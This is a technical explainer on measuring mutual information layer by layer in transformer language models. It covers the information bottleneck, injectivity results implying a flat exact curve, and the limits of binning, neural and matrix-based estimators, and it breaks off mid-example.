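# Layer-wise mutual information in transformer language models: locating where task-relevant information peaks

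## What does it mean to measure information layer by layer?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen, each of which revises the same set of internal vectors. To measure layer-wise mutual information, researchers estimate how much the vector at each layer reduces uncertainty about a target, such as the correct next word, and plot the estimates against layer number. The curve often rises, peaks before the last layer and then falls. Some researchers take the peak to mark the layer where the model's internal state is most useful for inputs unlike its training data. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on what the curve measures, which in turn depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, computes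 a prediction.

### From prompt to prediction

Suppose a prompt asks which planet is closest to the Sun, lists four options from A to D with Mercury as option C, and ends with "Answer:". A decoder-only transformer, the standard design for generating text, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. It then carries one vector per token position through its layers. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called the hidden state.

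Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each layer as two additions. An attention block comes first. At every position it compares the current vector with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of them (after a linear transformation) to the hidden state. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its own output. If hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, aₗ the attention update and fₗ the feed-forward update, then

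hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) defines the state after layer l, in the standard design, as the starting embedding plus every update up to and including that layer's. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that information added to it persists unless a later layer deletes it. They also saw hints that some components delete information by adding the negative of what they read.

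After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the planet question, this step uses only the last-token state, which is the vector at the colon after "Answer".

The information that state can contain changes a great deal with depth. Before the first layer, it is the embedding of a colon, identical for every question with the same ending (leaving aside any signal about position), so it carries no information about planets. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a zero-layer transformer, which can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any information about the answer that the colon's state later holds has come from the question and the options through attention, or from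 further processing of what attention brought.

Some recent models use more than one vector per position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model whose residual stream consists of several parallel vectors, which learned matrices mix between layers. Anyone plotting an information curve for such a model must first decide what counts as a layer's state. The GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that recur in this literature have the standard single vector per position.

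### Entropy and mutual information

The measuring tools come from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948 on two quantities that *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) describes as limits: entropy on how far data can be compressed, mutual information on how fast a channel can transmit it. Studies of neural networks use the same definitions, and *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) sets them out together. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable Y before anyone has looked at anything else:

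H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over all values y that Y can take. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits; natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who has seen a second variable Z:

H(Y | Z) = −Σ p(z) Σ p(y | z) log₂ p(y | z)

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

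I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Suppose the correct answers in a multiple-choice test set are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The entropy of the answer is then 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. If the last-token state at some layer always narrows the answer to two equally likely letters, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information between that state and the answer is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the state fully determined the answer, the mutual information would be 2 bits, the maximum possible, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the target.

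Mutual information is an average, so very different states can have the same value. For example, a state might determine the letter on half of the questions and carry no information about it on the rest. The remaining uncertainty is then 0 bits on one half and 2 bits on the other, which again gives 1 bit of mutual information. But the best possible guesser would be right 62.5% of the time with this state, compared with 50% with the earlier one. Curves of information and accuracy can therefore diverge even when both are exact.

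A language model's hidden state is a vector of hundreds or thousands of continuous numbers, and nobody knows its joint distribution with the answer. Every published curve of mutual information by layer is therefore an estimate from a finite sample.

### The information curve and its three settings

The information curve plots I(Zₗ; Y), the mutual information between the last-token state after layer l (Zₗ) and the target (Y), against l. In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) use this curve with the embedding of the true next token as Y. They call the layer where the estimate is highest the "generalization ridge", and in their experiments it usually comes some way before the final layer. The notation does not show which target, token position and sample of prompts were chosen.

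Whether information rises or falls across layers can depend on the target being measured. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained a transformer as a left-to-right language model and estimated how much information each token's state carried about the current token and the next one. Across the same states, information about the current token fell from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token rose. In a second transformer, trained to fill in masked words, information about the input token fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues were wary of estimating mutual information in so many dimensions, so they used other statistics for the rest of the study, with results that supported the same conclusions. They also cite earlier work on a recurrent language model that found a different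 pattern for a linguistic target, with the labelling of grammatical constituents improving up to a certain layer and then getting worse.

The target can also be either the correct answer or the model's own answer, which differ whenever the model is wrong. If the model is about to print the letter for Venus, its last state carries information about that letter even if Venus is the wrong answer. When the target is the model's top-ranked token, the exact curve must reach its ceiling at the last layer, because the unembedding computes that token from the last state alone. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) uses the model's own output as its reference, comparing the hidden state, the token probabilities and the shortlist of top candidates at each layer with those at the final layer. This is a sensible way to find out whether a shortened model would behave like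 the full one, but it doesn't measure whether that behaviour is correct.

Token position matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A token in the middle of the question therefore cannot carry anything about the options that follow it. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take the hidden states of a frozen model as input, to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false. The last token of the prompt cannot be used to compare several sampled answers to one question, since it precedes all of them. The last token of the generated answer comes after everything relevant, but repetition and drift late in the answer often degrade its state. Probes at the end of the first generated sentence did better.

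Mutual information between states and targets is defined over a set of prompts, not a single prompt, so a model's information curve depends on the test set. If every correct answer in the set were C, the target would have zero entropy and the curve would be zero at every layer, however capable the model. If long questions happened to have the answer A more often than short ones, any early state that reflected length would count as informative about the answer. Even without such accidents, the result depends on the data. Wang and colleagues always found the best layer for their probes somewhere in the middle of the network, but its exact position varied substantially across datasets and models.

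### Why researchers draw such curves

Much of the interest is practical, because anyone training a probe has to pick a layer, and trying them all takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues tested a range of statistics that need less computation and found none of the existing ones reliable, so they proposed their own, based on the number of dimensions in which the states effectively vary. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a more regular pattern. In five models of 16 to 32 layers, the best depth for reading off the quality of an answer was between 56% and 70% of the way up, though five models is a small sample. The best layer is also only the best for a particular readout, which may still be a poor one. In the three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the readout at the chosen layer identified correct answers less well than the model's own probabilities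 did, because it mostly detected whether a text was an answer at all.

Mutual information can also guide pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a model so that it takes less compute to run. *MI-PRUN* (2026) uses it this way. This calls for care, because a statistic that describes a model's states can rank layers quite differently from the effect of removing them. In *TELL-TALE* (2025), Naim, Sharma and colleagues removed layers one at a time, each time deleting the layer whose absence gave the highest accuracy on a validation set. In one case, removing a single layer raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on hard arithmetic word problems from 39% to 59%. When they chose layers by the similarity between representations instead, two deletions lowered the same model's accuracy on easy science questions from 79.5% to 58.5%. Similarity is a different statistic from mutual information, but both describe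 states rather than the effect of removing a layer.

Early exit also saves computation, by reading a prediction from an intermediate layer and skipping the rest. The system might be able to stop around the layer where the information curve levels off.

Layer-wise measurement also has a more ambitious, scientific use. If information peaks at layer 20 of 32, the model may solve the task around layer 20, while the remaining layers do something else, perhaps formatting the output or fitting quirks of the training data. Chang and colleagues propose a hypothesis of this kind.

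### Origins in the information bottleneck

Before the current generation of language models, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* to describe each layer of a network by how many bits of information it retains about the input, the desired output and the network's own prediction. In their view, a good network passes its input through a bottleneck, where each layer discards what is irrelevant to the label and keeps the rest.

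Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured mutual information layer by layer in networks small enough to calculate it directly. The input was a string of 12 binary digits, which allows 4,096 patterns, and no layer had more than 12 neurons. They sorted each neuron's activation into 30 bins, computed the mutual information from the resulting table of probabilities, and repeated this with 50 random initialisations. Early in training, information about the label rose quickly. Information about the input then shrank over a much longer phase, and they credited this compression with preventing overfitting.

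The claim turned out not to hold in general. In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) review experiments in which compression appeared with activation functions that flatten at both ends but disappeared with ReLU, a common alternative that does not. The networks classified about equally well in both cases. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also attribute the apparent compression in networks without random noise to the binning. The evidence is still somewhat mixed, because *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists a later study that found compression with ReLU on tasks whose inputs contained irrelevant information.

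Tishby and his co-authors treated a whole layer as one variable. Later research on language models kept their terms, but Voita and colleagues, and then Chang and colleagues, measured the state at a single token position, which can gain information from neighbouring positions between layers. This gain makes a true peak in the middle of the network possible for a single position, though not for a whole layer.

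### Containing, reading and using

Researchers use an information curve to answer three questions that are easy to confuse: what a state contains, what someone can easily read from it, and what the model uses.

Exact mutual information measures what a state contains, regardless of how hard the content is to extract. Any reversible scrambling of the vector leaves the value unchanged. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged that, for a deterministic rule, this makes mutual information insensitive to the rule's complexity. In the planet example, the state at the colon could hold the full 2 bits after an early layer merely because attention had copied the question and the options there. The answer follows from that text, so the information is present even though the model has not yet computed the answer.

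How easily the answer can be read from a state depends on the decoder. A linear probe might do no better than chance on a state that a larger network could decode perfectly. Usable information, or V-information, is the amount that a specified family of decoders can extract. By this measure, a layer can add information simply by rearranging the state into a form that those decoders can use more easily. The unembedding is also a linear decoder, which the model applies after its last layer.

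Neither quantity shows whether the model uses the information. Elhage and colleagues describe layers that write into different directions of the residual stream and read from it through their own projections, so a state can carry the letter C in a direction that no later layer reads. Chang and colleagues distinguish probes, which detect correlations, from interventions, in which a researcher changes an internal state or component and observes the output to test for causal influence. For the planet question, a researcher could replace the colon's state after layer 20 with the state from a prompt whose answer is A, then check whether the model prints A.

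## Can exact mutual information peak in the middle of a model?

In theory, exact mutual information almost never peaks in the middle of a model. A theorem about decoder-only transformers implies that, for the last-token state, it rises in the first layer or first few layers and then stays level to the end. The argument starts from the data processing inequality, an older and more general result that limits how much information any layer can hold but doesn't by itself rule out a peak at a single token position.

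### What the data processing inequality rules out

Let X be the prompt, Y the correct answer and Z anything that a model computes from the prompt. The data processing inequality states that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Anyone who knows the prompt X can work out Z, so X and Z together carry exactly as much information about the answer as X alone. Z alone can't carry more than the pair, so it can't carry more than X.

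Mutual information measures uncertainty for an ideal observer who already knows how every possible prompt relates to its answer, so a language model's weights can't add to it, even when they hold facts that the prompt leaves out. The planet question doesn't state that Mercury is closest to the Sun, but for that observer the question and its options determine the correct letter. I(X; Y) therefore equals H(Y), or 2 bits, before the model has done anything. When the target is the next word of ordinary text, the same prompt can have several continuations, so I(X; Y) is smaller than H(Y).

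The inequality also applies from one layer to the next. Write Sₗ for the hidden states of all positions after layer l, taken together. Layer l + 1 computes its output from Sₗ alone, so in a model with L layers

I(X; Y) ≥ I(S₁; Y) ≥ I(S₂; Y) ≥ … ≥ I(S_L; Y)

Exact mutual information measured on whole layers can stay level or fall with depth, but it can't rise. This holds because the layers form a Markov chain, which requires that nothing bypass the measured states. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) explain this condition for networks with skip connections in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*. The residual stream meets it because whatever a layer leaves unchanged stays in Sₗ.

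The last-token state differs because attention makes its next value depend on all of Sₗ, not just on its current value, Zₗ, as the update equations in *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) show. The state at the colon in the planet question can therefore gain information about the answer from one layer to the next. It could also lose that information, since the inequality allows a later layer to subtract the answer from the colon's state while copies remain elsewhere. The exact curve would then have a peak.

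If the model is accurate, though, the fall after such a peak must be small. Kolchinsky and colleagues made this argument for classifiers, in reply to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's proposal that late layers trade some predictive information for compression. When a network makes no errors, its last layer determines the correct label and so holds the full H(Y), which is the most any layer can hold. By the data processing inequality, every earlier layer must hold at least as much as the last. All layers therefore hold the same amount of information about the label, though they can differ in how much they retain about the input.

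For a network that makes some errors, Fano's inequality limits how much information about the answer can be lost between layers. If p is the error rate and k the number of possible answers, the uncertainty about the answer that remains after the last layer is at most h(p) + p log₂(k − 1), where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. For example, if a model gets 95% of four-option questions right, at most 0.37 bits of uncertainty remain given its final last-token state, so the exact mutual information can't have fallen by more than 0.37 bits from any earlier peak.

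### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) rules out even this small fall. It proves that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different last-token states. "Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights. Exceptions exist, but the probability of drawing one is zero.

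The proof uses the fact that the usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes them exactly around every point. Exponentials, softmax and the common activation function GELU are all real-analytic, and so is any function built by adding, multiplying or chaining such functions. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is therefore an analytic function of the model's weights. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. To prove that the two states differ for almost all weights, it is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which they differ.

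Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give two different prompts different final states. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, the construction switches off every layer and gives the two final tokens, or the two final positions, different starting vectors. If the prompts first differ at an earlier position, one attention head in the first layer attends almost entirely to that position and copies its content into the final state, with everything else switched off. So the distance between the final states is nonzero for some weights, and the weights that make the two prompts collide have measure zero. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same conclusion holds for all pairs at once.

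Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step is an analytic map from old weights to new ones, and it is locally reversible outside a set of measure zero. A step can therefore stretch and bend regions of weight space, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

They also searched for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code, recorded the last-token states, and compared about 5 billion pairs, counting any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. They found none at any layer of the GPT-2 and Gemma-3 models, and the distances typically grew with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway up and 0.620 after the last. For two of the models they then took the ten prompts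 with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion per model. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions at any layer of Llama 3 and Qwen models.

One of the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues bears directly on what late layers discard. They built 10,000 prompts that opened with different passages from Wikipedia and all ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so the next token was always "dog". In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, no two last-token states were closer than 6.2, so the passage could still be identified from the final state even though it had no bearing on the prediction.

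Exceptions are easy to construct deliberately. For example, if two tokens have identical embedding vectors, replacing one with the other doesn't change the model's hidden states. The theorem also doesn't cover rounding (quantisation) or activation functions such as ReLU, whose graph has a corner at zero. The exclusion of such functions matters little for current models, because all 18 that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, use analytic activations.

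The proof also assumes that each position has its own learned vector, as in GPT-2, whereas Llama and Qwen models encode position inside attention. It assumes training by plain gradient descent, on the full data or in batches, whereas developers usually train large models with adaptive variants such as Adam. The collision tests are more direct evidence for models that don't meet these assumptions.

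### From distinct states to a flat curve

Nikolaou and colleagues state the theorem for the last layer, but an information curve requires it at every layer. Removing all the layers after layer l leaves a shorter decoder-only transformer whose final state is Zₗ. This shorter model wasn't trained on its own, but if the full model's trained weights have a continuous distribution, so does any subset of them. The proof also needs only one working attention layer, so the theorem holds for every layer from the first upwards, as the layer-by-layer tests would suggest.

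The data processing inequality now applies in both directions. The model computes Zₗ from the prompt, so I(Zₗ; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). Since no two prompts share a state, an ideal observer could also look up which prompt had produced Zₗ. That makes the prompt a function of the state, so I(X; Y) ≤ I(Zₗ; Y). Both can be true only if

I(Zₗ; Y) = I(X; Y) for every layer l ≥ 1

For the planet question, the exact mutual information is 0 bits before the first layer and 2 bits after every layer. In a model whose attention reaches back only a limited number of tokens, the rise to 2 bits can take several layers, because information from the start of a long prompt has to travel in stages. The curve then stays flat, as it does in other models.

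This flat curve is an inference from the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues don't state it for labels or next tokens, but they make a closely related point. They remark that if the residual stream preserves information, learning can't proceed from layer to layer purely by compression, the process that the information bottleneck account proposed.

We can also learn almost nothing about a particular model from the flat curve. The theorem already holds at initialisation, so from the first layer on, exact mutual information follows the same curve in a transformer with random weights, a fully trained one, and one that gets most of its answers wrong. Even a layer that deletes an earlier update leaves at least a faint trace of it unless the cancellation is perfect, which has probability zero.

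### The same problem in smaller networks

Researchers had met this difficulty before, in the dispute over whether neural networks compress their inputs. Most of the networks in that dispute were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same activations. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that such a network almost always keeps distinct inputs distinct if its activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is. When the inputs come from a finite list, every layer then holds the full H(X) about the input and the full I(X; Y) about the label, whatever the weights. When the inputs are continuous, the information about the input is infinite. The information about the input can't rise and fall during training in either case, so the changes that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted must have come from the way it was estimated.

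Goldfeld and Polyanskiy estimated mutual information by sorting a network's activations into bins, and varied the width of the bins. The network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the exact mutual information was ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats. With bins 0.0001 wide, the estimate stayed at about 8.3 nats for every hidden layer through almost all of training. Wider bins gave very different curves for the same network.

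Estimated information about the input can increase from one layer to the next, even though the data processing inequality rules this out for the exact information in the same network. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, explains that the exact second layer is a function of the exact first layer, but the binned second layer is not a function of the binned first layer, because the network can map two states in the same bin to different bins. In one network that Geiger discusses, a layer of 12 neurons followed a layer of 2, and the estimate was higher in the wider layer throughout training because that layer had more bins to spread the inputs over.

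An estimate can also be inconsistent with a network's accuracy. Geiger cites a study that estimated roughly 1 bit of information about the label in the last layer of a network that recognised handwritten digits with 96.93% accuracy. If the ten digits are about equally common, Fano's inequality implies that this accuracy requires about 3 bits. An estimated curve that falls steeply towards the last layer of an accurate language model is suspect for the same reason.

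Geiger also concludes that curves made with different estimators may measure different things even when their axes have the same labels, so two studies can appear to conflict or agree when they do neither.

### What a real observer can tell apart

Layer-wise curves can still be useful, because actual observers have limited precision and limited ability to decode, and the flat curve applies only to an ideal observer without those limits.

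Finite precision is the weakest objection to the flat curve. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, stress that real transformers operate on a finite number of bits, so the theorem can't hold for prompts of unlimited length. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. But researchers compute information curves from a limited set of prompts, and these collisions don't appear on large test sets. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the weights of several models to 4 bits, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* reports none after rounding activations to 8 bits. Such rounding is too fine to create a peak in the middle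 of a curve.

Mutual information measured at a coarser resolution can peak in the middle of a model even when exact mutual information doesn't. For example, the states for four equally likely answers, A, B, C and D, might form tight clusters that are 0.01 apart at one layer and 1 apart at the next. The exact mutual information would be 2 bits at both layers. A measurement that can't distinguish states less than 0.1 apart would find 0 bits at the first layer and 2 bits at the second. If a third layer moved the clusters back to 0.01 apart, the coarse measurement would peak at the second layer while the exact value stayed at 2 bits.

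Goldfeld and Polyanskiy review work that made such limits part of the network itself by adding random noise to the output of every neuron, in both training and use, so that mutual information depended on the weights. With small amounts of noise, the networks performed about as well as ordinary ones and learned similar representations. Their information about the input fell during part of training because inputs with the same label gathered into clusters. Ordinary networks formed such clusters too, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's binned estimates had detected this change in geometry rather than a loss of information.

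The geometry of transformer states also changes with depth. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100 prompts, continued each with 1,000 different tokens, and compared the resulting last-token states. The average smallest distance between states rose from 1.85 after the first layer to 4.64 after the twelfth, while the effective number of dimensions in which they varied fell from about 21 to 16. An observer with a fixed amount of noise would find the later states easier to tell apart, but one who first rescaled every layer to the same size might find the opposite. Geiger notes that multiplying all the activations by a constant can change a noise-based or binned estimate of mutual information, but not its exact value.

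A classifier that reads its input with perfect precision may still need to learn how to decode it. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) analyse this case mathematically in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*. The data processing inequality implies that processing the data can't improve the best possible classifier, which is based on the true distribution. Their classifier instead uses training examples to estimate the average of each of two classes of high-dimensional points, then assigns each new point to the class with the nearer average. Before classification, a processing step reduces the number of dimensions but keeps the direction that separates the classes. For balanced classes, they prove that this step lowers the approximate error rate for any finite number of training examples.

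The effect can be large. With 10 training examples per class and cloud centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 30% in 1,000 dimensions and about 10% after reduction to 100. The best possible classifier would be wrong 2.3% of the time in both cases, because the reduction removes nothing relevant to the class. A layer of a language model could help a probe in the same way, by making the answer easier to learn from a limited sample without adding any information about it.

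How easily a prompt can be recovered from hidden states depends on the resources available. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the model reproduces the observed states. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds on average, but it requires the model's weights and the states at all positions. The theorem guarantees that the last-token state alone identifies the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work. The model's own later layers are also limited in what they can extract. Geiger points out that a layer can hold everything about the label while the rest of the network cannot extract it, so the output is poor despite the high mutual information.

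An information curve can therefore meaningfully rise and fall if researchers specify how the states are observed, whether through a bin width, a noise level, or a family of decoders, as in usable information. The generalization ridge study uses a matrix-based estimator for this purpose, which works from the similarities between states. If the theorem holds for the models that Chang and colleagues tested, the exact information about the next token is the same on both sides of the peak they found, so the peak reflects how those similarities change with depth.

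## How is mutual information estimated from a sample of hidden states?

Because the joint distribution of states and targets is unknown, researchers estimate mutual information from counts in bins, distances between neighbours, the scores of a trained network, or a table of similarities. None of these methods reliably recovers the exact value from the few hundred or few thousand prompts usually available. The matrix-based estimator used to find the generalization ridge avoids this problem by measuring a different quantity, but that quantity can differ threefold between two layers even when the answer can be identified equally well from both.

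### Why counting fails

The most direct way to estimate mutual information is to count how often each state occurs with each target and insert the frequencies into the formula, but this works only if states recur. In *Information Flows of Diverse Autoencoders*, Lee and Jo (2021) point out that n units have 2ⁿ possible configurations even if we record only whether each unit is on or off. That is about a million configurations for 20 units. A hidden state in GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates, which gives about 10²³¹ configurations when recorded this way.

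In practice, every state in the sample occurs only once. Each state therefore appears to determine its target, so the estimated conditional entropy is zero and the estimated mutual information equals the entropy of the targets in the sample. The result is the same at every layer, and would be the same if the targets were assigned to the prompts at random. Counting does work in networks whose units take only a few values. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes exact mutual information for such low-precision networks, but warns that at ordinary precision the values are largely uninformative because almost nothing is lost between layers.

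Describing the state more coarsely reduces the number of prompts needed, but that number can still be large. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a sample size that guarantees an interval of a chosen width for any discrete distribution. This sample size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the table of counts. If we reduce each state to ten yes-or-no features and the target has four options, the table has 4,096 cells. To be 95% sure that the frequencies differ from the true probabilities by no more than 0.1 in total, we would need about 570,000 prompts. Fewer may be enough in a favourable case, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

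### Bins, neighbours and trained critics

Binned estimates depend on the width of the bins, as the dispute over compression showed. Very narrow bins bring back the problem with direct counting because most points are then alone in their bins, as Geiger notes. Bins that adapt to the activity in each layer avoid some arbitrary choices, but they give different results from fixed bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares the two on the same ReLU network and finds consistently less compression with fixed bins.

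Instead of using bins, nearest-neighbour estimators infer the density around each sample from the distance to its closest neighbours. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) proves that, at any fixed number of dimensions, the number of samples these estimators need grows exponentially with the true mutual information. A more basic problem is that hidden states have many dimensions. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain that an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)ᴷ samples, where A is the range of each coordinate, a is the size of the distribution's finest detail, and K is the total number of dimensions of the two variables. They report that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

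Neural estimators train a network, called a critic, to tell true pairs of state and target from mismatched ones. MINE (mutual information neural estimation) takes the critic's average score on true pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average exponentiated score on mismatched pairs. A few mismatched pairs with very high scores can dominate the exponentiated average, so the estimate fluctuates. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2020) shows that under some conditions the variance of this estimate grows exponentially with the true mutual information. It also shows that existing neural estimators violated basic properties of mutual information such as the data processing inequality.

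InfoNCE instead trains the critic to pick out the true partner from a batch of candidates. Its estimates vary less, but they can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. This limit doesn't matter when the target is one of four letters, but it could flatten the layer-wise curve when the target is the next token from a large vocabulary.

Critics can also memorise their training pairs. Abdelaleem and colleagues saw estimates on training data rise past the true value with no visible sign of error, so they stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks. With this rule, 256 samples were enough to recover the 4 bits shared by two 500-dimensional variables, because only ten underlying dimensions carried the dependence. When they spread the same 4 bits over all 500 dimensions, even 100,000 samples were too few.

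Information about a small set of answers may well have this simple structure. In one test, pairs of distorted images shared only the identity of a handwritten digit, which is about 3.3 bits of information. The method estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs of 784-pixel images. Language model states may or may not be as favourable, and the test needed far more samples than the 100 per estimate in the ridge study.

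### What no sample can guarantee

Some limits apply to every estimator. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information, correct at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50, the bound will be no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats

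with a probability of at least 96%, however large the true value. The proof compares a distribution that has a huge number of rare outcomes with one that has only a few times N². A sample of size N will probably contain no rare outcome twice in either case, so nobody can tell the two distributions apart. The smaller one has an entropy of roughly 2 ln N, and a safe lower bound can't be much higher than that. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

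This limit is not the main obstacle to estimating how much information each layer carries about a target. With 100 prompts, the limit is 14.2 nats, which exceeds the entropy of a choice among 128,000 tokens (at most 11.8 nats) or four letters (at most 1.4 nats). The limit matters much more for information about the input, which can run to hundreds of bits.

A more serious problem for information curves is that lower bounds can't show a decline. If a lower bound is 1.2 nats at layer 20 and 0.7 at layer 30, the true value could still be 1.3 at both. Showing a decline requires an upper bound at the later layer that is below the lower bound at the earlier one. MINE and InfoNCE are both built from lower bounds, so a drop in either may only mean that the later states were harder for the critic to use. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the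 other. This did better than the lower bounds in their experiments, but the difference isn't guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

### The matrix-based estimator

Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2014) set out to avoid estimating a probability distribution altogether. Their method, in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, starts from the similarity between every pair of samples. In the form that Chang and colleagues use, with the bandwidth σ set to 1, it works as follows:

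1. Run N prompts through the model, record the last-token state at the chosen layer for each, and divide each state by its length so that it becomes a unit vector.
2. Fill an N × N table with the similarities exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where zᵢ and zⱼ are the unit vectors for prompts i and j. This function is the Gaussian kernel. Identical states have similarity 1, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
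3. Divide the table by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which here equals N. Call the result G.
4. Compute H(Z) = −tr(G log G), which is the same as −Σ λ ln λ over the eigenvalues λ of G.
5. Do the same for the vectors that represent the targets, which gives H(Y).
6. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, divide by the trace of the product, and compute the entropy of the result, H(Z,Y).
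7. The estimate is H(Z) + H(Y) − H(Z,Y).

The eigenvalues are never negative and sum to 1, so they can be treated like probabilities in step 4. The entropy ranges from zero, when all the states are identical and one eigenvalue is 1, to ln N, when no state resembles any other and all N eigenvalues are 1/N. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) therefore describes this entropy as a measure of diversity, or of the effective number of dimensions. In step 6, two prompts count as similar only if both their states and their targets are similar.

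The matrix-based estimate shares several properties with Shannon mutual information. The joint entropy is at least as large as either separate entropy and no larger than their sum, so the estimate is never negative. Bach (2022) shows in *Information Theory with Kernel Methods* that kernel entropies of this kind equal Shannon entropy exactly when different values have zero similarity. He also proves that kernel relative entropy, from which mutual information can be derived, never exceeds Shannon's version. The estimate therefore can't exceed the exact mutual information calculated by treating the sample as the whole population.

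But it can fall far below that value. *DiME* (Skean, Hoyos Osorio and colleagues, 2023), which builds on the method, stresses that matrix-based quantities "are not estimators of Shannon's entropy nor mutual information". *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023) makes the same point about kernel entropy. Stretching or bending the states with a reversible function changes their similarity table but not their Shannon mutual information. The matrix-based value also can't exceed ln N, even for two identical continuous variables, whose mutual information is infinite.

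A larger sample brings matrix-based estimates closer only to the kernel quantity for the whole population. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues prove that the rate of this convergence doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is why the method seems to avoid the problem that ruins binning. Lee and Jo note that matrix-based estimates, like binned ones, can rise between layers where the data processing inequality forbids it. They avoided these violations by using activation functions that kept most layers on a common scale. In a simple case where they could compute the exact mutual information, the matrix-based estimate was accurate.

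### Two layers that identify the class perfectly

A small hypothetical example shows how much the estimate can differ from Shannon information. Two prompts have answer A and two have answer B, and two perpendicular unit vectors represent the answers. At one layer, the states for A and B are also perpendicular unit vectors, so the squared distance between them is 2. At a later layer, it is 0.2. At both layers, prompts with the same answer have practically identical states.

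If s is the similarity between the classes, the normalised table has eigenvalues (1 + s)/2, (1 − s)/2, 0 and 0. With a bandwidth of 1, the values are:

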